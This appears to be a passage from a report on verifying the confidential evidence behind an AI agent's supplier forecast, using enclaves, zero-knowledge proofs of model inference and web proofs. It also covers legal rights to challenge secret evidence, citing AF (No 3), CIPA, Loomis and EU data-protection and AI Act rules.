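Enclaves shift trust to the chipmaker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists possible weaknesses, including the chipmaker's keys, its firmware, and side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that let an attacker infer what the enclave is doing. Nvidia's stated threat model for the H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze. A reviewer therefore has less reason to trust an enclave in the manufacturer's own building, so the manufacturer should rent the machine from a third party.

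Someone must also keep the list of approved programs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. If the agency keeps the list itself, it has a conflict of interest, so the paper prefers an independent holder such as a regulator or standards body. In the supplier case, the outside auditor could hold it.

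The program's answers can leak information too. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of suspects, so six well-chosen questions are enough to identify one customer out of 40. The two sides should agree on a fixed set of questions before the enclave receives any evidence.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, and it doesn't require a special chip. For example, the manufacturer could prove that its shipping records include more than 20 late deliveries without showing any record.

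The prover first commits to the hidden data, as the manufacturer did with its hash. It then writes the computation as a large set of equations and shows that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Checking every equation would take as long as repeating the computation, so the verifier tests them with random challenges.

Xia and colleagues describe sumcheck, a method behind many of these proofs. It lets a verifier confirm the total of 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers in *n* short rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial of low degree *d*, and the verifier picks a random point at which to continue. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The chance that a false total survives all the rounds is therefore at most

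*n* × *d* / *F*

where *F* is the number of points the verifier can choose from. For about a billion numbers, *n* is 30. With *d* = 3 and *F* = 2<sup>124</sup>, a false total would survive less than once in 10<sup>35</sup> attempts.

Sumcheck alone doesn't hide anything. The prover also has to mask its replies with random values so that they reveal nothing about the data, and not every system does this.

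### Proof that a website sent the data

The manufacturer can't share the shipping database under its licence, but a reviewer may doubt that the agent copied the figures correctly. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a web proof, which adds an outside notary to the encrypted connection that browsers use for secure sites.

1. The agent and the notary open the connection together, and neither can complete it without the other.
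2. The agent reads the page. The notary handles only encrypted data and never learns what the page contains.
3. The notary signs a commitment to everything the site sent.
4. The agent shows the reviewer only the lines that matter. The reviewer checks them against the notary's signature and the site's own key.

The manufacturer could show the line that gives the share of late shipments and hide the rest of the page. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) adds a zero-knowledge proof that a program processed the page correctly. The reviewer sees only the program's result, but can rule out that the agent swapped the data, used another site or altered the page after receiving it.

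A web proof shows what the site sent during that session. The reviewer must trust the notary not to collude with the manufacturer, since together they could fake a transcript. The notary must also take part while the agent is connected, so the manufacturer can't produce a web proof for last month's search now. For the two filings and the wire report, a link is simpler and is enough.

### Proof that a model produced the output

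Proofs about language models have become much faster. The table takes the first two systems from Xia and colleagues and the last two from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The test machines differed, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
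| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 111 | 18.8 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 134.8 MiB |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't otherwise tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for or from a cheaper substitute. To let them check, the developer commits to the model once and then proves that each response came from it. In September 2026, Ansari estimated that such proofs needed roughly five to ten more years of research. Anthropic released FlashProve less than two months later.

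Proving still takes far longer than running the model. By Song's figures, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a standard system takes to read the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. But at current rental prices, a proof covering 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, costs 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a $2,000,000 purchasing decision.

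By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, and Solberg tested it on up to 16,384 tokens. That length might be enough for the last step, in which a model reads the key passages and returns a forecast, but not for a run with 80 searches.

Both systems also prove computations by a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds slightly differently between machines. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The manufacturer would therefore have to make the forecast with the whole-number version, or the proof would not cover the computation that produced it.

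Most importantly, the systems don't hide the prompt, which the manufacturer needs to keep secret because it contains the memo. FlashProve hides the model's weights from a user who wrote the prompt and so already knows it. Sable hides neither the weights nor the prompt, and Solberg recommends it for auditors and for models whose weights are already public.

Song's FlashProve-Next is closer to what the manufacturer needs. It is designed to hide prompts and the documents a model's tools return, and it works with the model's normal arithmetic. To save time, it checks a random sample of the computation. At the default setting, a provider could falsify just under half the work behind every response and still pass. A stricter setting needs more samples and takes longer. Song has proved a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters in about 450 seconds, but hasn't finished the mathematical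 argument that this faster version reveals nothing.

A faster method reveals only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes committing to all the values a model computed, which took 5.8 milliseconds, and later revealing those along one path through the computation. For comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion parameters. But the revealed values depend on the prompt, so the faster method is better suited to public evidence than to the memo.

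With any of these systems, the reviewer has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it. FlashProve's developers had a computer check the proof that their protocol is sound, but they only tested the program that runs the protocol.

### Genuine evidence can still mislead

Hashes and enclave attestations don't show that evidence is true. If the Defense Intelligence Agency had hashed every report on Curveball, it could have proved that nobody had altered them, and an enclave could have attested that a model summarised them as agreed. His invented claim about mobile weapons plants would still have been false. Song makes the same point about AI services, noting that FlashProve-Next doesn't protect against false information from outside tools.

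A proof also can't show that evidence is typical. Suppose one in ten of the supplier's customers has had a serious delay. If the manufacturer asks 15 customers, it has about a 79% chance of finding at least one with a genuine complaint (1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>). If it finds exactly one, it could commit to that customer's memo and leave out the 14 contented replies, and every hash would still match. The reviewer needs to know how many customers the manufacturer asked and what the others said, and can only find out by asking.

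Committing to the full log of each run would at least stop the manufacturer from dropping a document after seeing the forecast. It wouldn't expose a document that the agent never opened, or a run that the manufacturer never logged.

A proof could do harm if readers misunderstand it. In the experiments described earlier, citations raised trust although few people opened them, and a phrase such as "cryptographically verified" might also raise trust even if few people check the proof. The report should state exactly what the manufacturer can prove, for example "We can show that we have held this evidence unchanged since 14 September."

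For the supplier forecast, a reviewer bound to confidentiality and a published hash are a sensible combination. The hash takes little effort to publish and helps the reviewer detect a doctored file. The reviewer can also phone the customer and ask for delivery records. An enclave is worth setting up if the customer won't let any outsider read the memo but will allow a program to test it.

| Question | Method | Whom or what to trust | Present cost |
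|---|---|---|---|
| Does the confidential evidence support the report? | Bound human reviewer | The reviewer, and whoever supplied the files | Hours of expert time |
| Has anyone changed the memo since the forecast? | Published hash | The hash function and the timestamping service | Almost nothing |
| Did the agreed test run on the sealed evidence? | Secure enclave | The chip's maker and the holder of the program list | Little extra computing, but needs a model the operator can run itself |
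| Did this website send these figures? | Web proof | The notary | A notary who takes part in the connection |
| Did this model produce this output? | Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | About 40 to 90 times the computing of an ordinary run |
| Is the memo true, typical and fairly chosen? | No proof; a reviewer can investigate | The reviewer, and the people who answer the questions | Depends on how far the reviewer looks |

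## When the person affected has a right to challenge the judgment

The supplier's owner might accept that the memo is genuine and the reviewer honest, and still object that nobody asked for the supplier's side. Under the disclosure rule used so far, an answer is valuable only if it might expose an error, so asking would have no value if the manufacturer were certain that the owner had no good answer.

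Courts have often rejected this reasoning, but the best-known cases concern terrorism suspects, criminal defendants and a phone customer. None involved a research agent, so applying these cases to research agents takes some judgment.

### A right to answer even a strong case

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, discussed this issue most fully in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called AF (No 3). Under a 2005 law, the Home Secretary could impose a control order on anyone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The strictest orders came close to house arrest.

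AF, one of three men who appealed, didn't know the essence of the case against him because it was in secret material. The judge and a special advocate read that material. The advocate was a lawyer who represented AF's interests in the secret hearings but needed the court's permission to speak to him after reading it. The advocate could test whether the evidence was reliable and consistent, but couldn't offer an innocent explanation that only AF knew.

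All nine judges allowed the appeals, following that February's ruling by the European Court of Human Rights. The government had to tell each man enough about the allegations for him to give his special advocate effective instructions, but it could withhold the detailed evidence and its sources. If the men heard only general assertions and the case rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material, the hearing was unfair, however strong that material was. The European court's example was an allegation that someone attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The suspect could offer an alibi without learning who had reported him.

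The government could still refuse to disclose, but the court could then stop it from relying on the material, and an order that depended on the material would fail. The Home Secretary revoked AF's order in August 2009, according to a later judgment also called *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*.

Lord Hoffmann agreed to the result only because the UK was bound to follow the European court, whose decision he thought wrong. He pointed out that God lost nothing by revealing what he knew when he asked Adam whether he had eaten from the tree, but a government may lose a great deal by disclosing its evidence. Where disclosure would endanger the public, Lord Hoffmann would have let a court consider whether an answer from the person affected could make any difference. He added that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is irrefutable.

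Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, largely accepted that last point, believing that courts could have used the looser rule without a significant risk of unjust results. He still preferred the strict one, partly because suspicion can rest on a misreading that only the suspect can correct, and a judge can't reliably identify those cases. His other reasons had little to do with accuracy. People punished without an explanation will resent it, as will their families, and the public needs to see justice done instead of taking it on trust.

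A manufacturer owes a supplier less than a state owes a man under curfew, and Lord Phillips tied the minimum to consequences as severe as those of a control order. But his point about misreadings applies strongly to the supplier forecast, because the owner knows more about the factory than the agent could learn from any source it consulted.

### What can replace a secret document

The US *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) covers criminal cases in which the defence needs secret government information. When the prosecution hands over documents before trial, the judge may let it delete secret items, replace a document with a summary, or admit the facts that the document would tend to prove. The prosecution can explain its reasons to the judge alone, but the court must keep that explanation under seal for any appeal.

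If the judge later rules that the defendant may use a secret at trial, the government can again propose a summary or an admission. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If no substitute meets that standard and the government still objects to disclosure, the judge must normally dismiss the charges. If dismissing the whole case would not serve the interests of justice, the judge can instead drop some charges, decide the disputed issue against the government, or exclude a witness's testimony.

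A judge who hears only the prosecution's reasons may not realise how a small detail would help the defence. An appeal court can use the sealed record to review the judge's decision, but it may not know the defence's plans either. In the supplier case, the reviewer should therefore hear from the owner before approving a summary of the memo.

An admission can sometimes protect a source better than a summary can. Suppose the customer acknowledges in the memo a design change that caused part of the delay. A summary that mentioned the change would identify the customer. The manufacturer could instead tell the owner, "We accept that one delay we considered was not entirely your fault." The owner then benefits from the fact without learning its source.

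### When the method is the secret

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), the defendant knew the allegations against him but not how a program had scored him. The state accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that compares a defendant with groups of offenders. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and gave him sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in prison.

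Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the weight of each factor secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

The court upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him. He could have corrected any mistakes. The sentencing judge had seen the same report and said the sentence would have been the same without it.

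The court also set limits for later cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

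*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The judgment supports this criticism. Because the method was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender, yet the court concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate.

The sentencing judge had told Loomis that the risk tools were among the reasons for ruling out probation. This weakens the court's best defence, which is that a score does little harm if it only confirms other evidence. Written warnings don't solve the problem, because a judge who knows that a method is secret still can't tell whether it has gone wrong in the case at hand. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to consider whether the secrecy violated Loomis's rights.

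European law gives people more. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK suggested that her credit was very good. When she asked for an explanation, the company claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret.

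The court ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one she had seen, the company had to explain that too.

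A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws that let trade secrets automatically block access need revising.

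CK may still be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could test the explanation. The European court didn't require all of this. People can check their own data separately, and the authority can inspect whatever it needs. This power protects CK only if the authority has the time and skill to use it. Companies may worry about leaks, but the law binds the authority's staff to secrecy even after they leave.

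### How far European law reaches a research agent

The right CK used comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people, not companies. The right covers decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. An operator whose agent rates job applicants should therefore expect such requests, even if a manager formally makes each choice.

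The GDPR also gives people a right to any available information about where an organisation got their data, if not from them. An applicant could use this right to ask who had criticised them. To refuse, an operator that had promised the critic secrecy would have to rely on the critic's rights, and would presumably have to let the authority or a court weigh those against the applicant's.

The principles "actually applied" are harder to explain when a research agent produces the rating. A credit-scoring company can read its formula, but the operator of a research agent has to rely on the removal tests described earlier. The operator can also change one fact about the applicant, run the agent repeatedly, and report how the rating changes.

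Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that covers decisions people make with an AI system's help. A person affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit but not those that forecast a company's deliveries.

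Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 86 itself wasn't postponed, but until those rules apply, it is doubtful whether any system legally counts as high-risk. Someone could still argue that the right is usable now because Annex III already names the systems, so an operator is safer if it can already explain its decisions.

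The EU justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. But the delay also holds up the notice people need to use the right. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists a grace period for the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The amending law leaves the GDPR intact, so someone in CK's position loses nothing, but the gap affects people whose cases a human decided with an AI system's help.

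### An independent person and a minimum disclosure

| Situation | Who sees everything | What the affected person gets | If the holder still refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control orders (UK) | Judge and special advocate | Allegations specific enough to answer | The government can't rely on the material |
| Secret evidence in criminal trials (US) | Judge | A summary or admission that serves the defence about as well | The judge normally dismisses the charges |
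| Automated credit scores (EU) | Authority or court | An explanation of the method, and whatever else the authority or court allows | The authority or court can order disclosure |
| COMPAS scores (Wisconsin) | Nobody in court | The scores, the answers behind them and warnings | The judge may still consider the scores |
| High-risk AI systems (EU) | Article 86 doesn't specify | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 86 doesn't specify |

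In the first three situations, an independent person can examine the secret, and the affected person learns enough to respond. Wisconsin provided no independent examination and gave the affected person only part of the information needed to respond.

The last column matters as much as the other two because, without a penalty for refusing, an operator has a strong incentive to call its evidence too sensitive to summarise. Baroness Hale, in a passage that Lord Phillips quoted in AF (No 3), observed that authorities elsewhere had found, when pushed, that they could disclose more than they first thought. An operator can put the same pressure on itself by deciding in advance not to act on evidence it can't disclose to the affected person in any form.

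### What the supplier's owner needs to know

The owner may have no legal right to an explanation, because the supplier is a company and the purchasing manager made the decision. The manufacturer would still benefit from offering one, since it would also lose a good supplier if the forecast were wrong.

The agent can start by asking, as in AF (No 3), whether the secret evidence was decisive. Without the memo and the interview, the forecast falls from 70% to 39%. If the manufacturer would keep the supplier at a forecast of 39%, the two confidential sources were decisive, and the owner needs to know their substance. If it would drop the supplier even at 39%, the filings, the wire report and the shipping data may give the owner enough to answer.

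The wording then has to be specific enough to answer but not specific enough to identify anyone.

| What the manufacturer tells the owner | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| "We have concerns about your reliability." | Deny it |
| "We have information that your bracket deliveries have run seriously late this year." | Show delivery records, explain the cause or prove that it is fixed |
| "Brackets ordered in March arrived eleven weeks late." | Answer fully, but also look up who ordered them |

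If 12 of the supplier's 40 customers bought brackets this year, the second version is probably safe. It also leaves out the production line, a detail that might make the owner suspect an employee. As with any summary, the manufacturer should still test it on someone who knows the industry.

Sometimes any wording would reveal the source. If only one customer had bought brackets, even the second version would identify that customer. Lord Hope acknowledged in AF (No 3) that in some cases the details can't be separated from the sources. The manufacturer should then ask the customer whether it will allow more disclosure. If the customer refuses, the manufacturer should make its decision without the memo, which lowers the forecast to 54%. The agent has to repeat its searches without the memo, not just leave it out of the report, and someone who hasn't read it should make the decision.

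### Steps after a challenge arrives

1. Stop any scheduled deletion of the evidence, unless a promise to a source requires it, and put the decision on hold if the business can wait. Confirm that the request really comes from the owner, since a rival could pose as one. Check which laws apply and their deadlines. The GDPR normally allows one month for a reply.
2. Send the owner the public evidence and the agreed wording about the confidential evidence. Say that an AI agent made the forecast and that a person will consider the reply.
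3. Give everything to an independent reviewer. Let the reviewer question the owner after reading the confidential material, which special advocates could do only with the court's permission. The reviewer can agree the questions with the manufacturer beforehand so that they don't reveal a source.
4. Add the owner's reply to the evidence record and run the agent again. The owner has an interest in the outcome, so the reviewer should check the reply like any other evidence.
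5. Tell the owner the result, the reasons for it and where to complain next. If the forecast has changed, send the correction to everyone who received the old one.

Suppose the owner replies that a broken press caused the delays, and provides records showing that every order has arrived on time since it was replaced. The reviewer confirms this with several customers, chosen to avoid singling out the one that wrote the memo. The delays that the customer and the employee described were real, but they are now much weaker evidence about the next six months. If the two accounts and the new records together multiply the odds by 1.5, where the accounts alone had multiplied them by 3.6, the forecast drops from 70% to 49%.

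An owner could also try to identify informants by sending repeated challenges and comparing the replies. The manufacturer can limit this by using the same wording in every reply and reopening the case only if the owner offers new evidence or the forecast changes.
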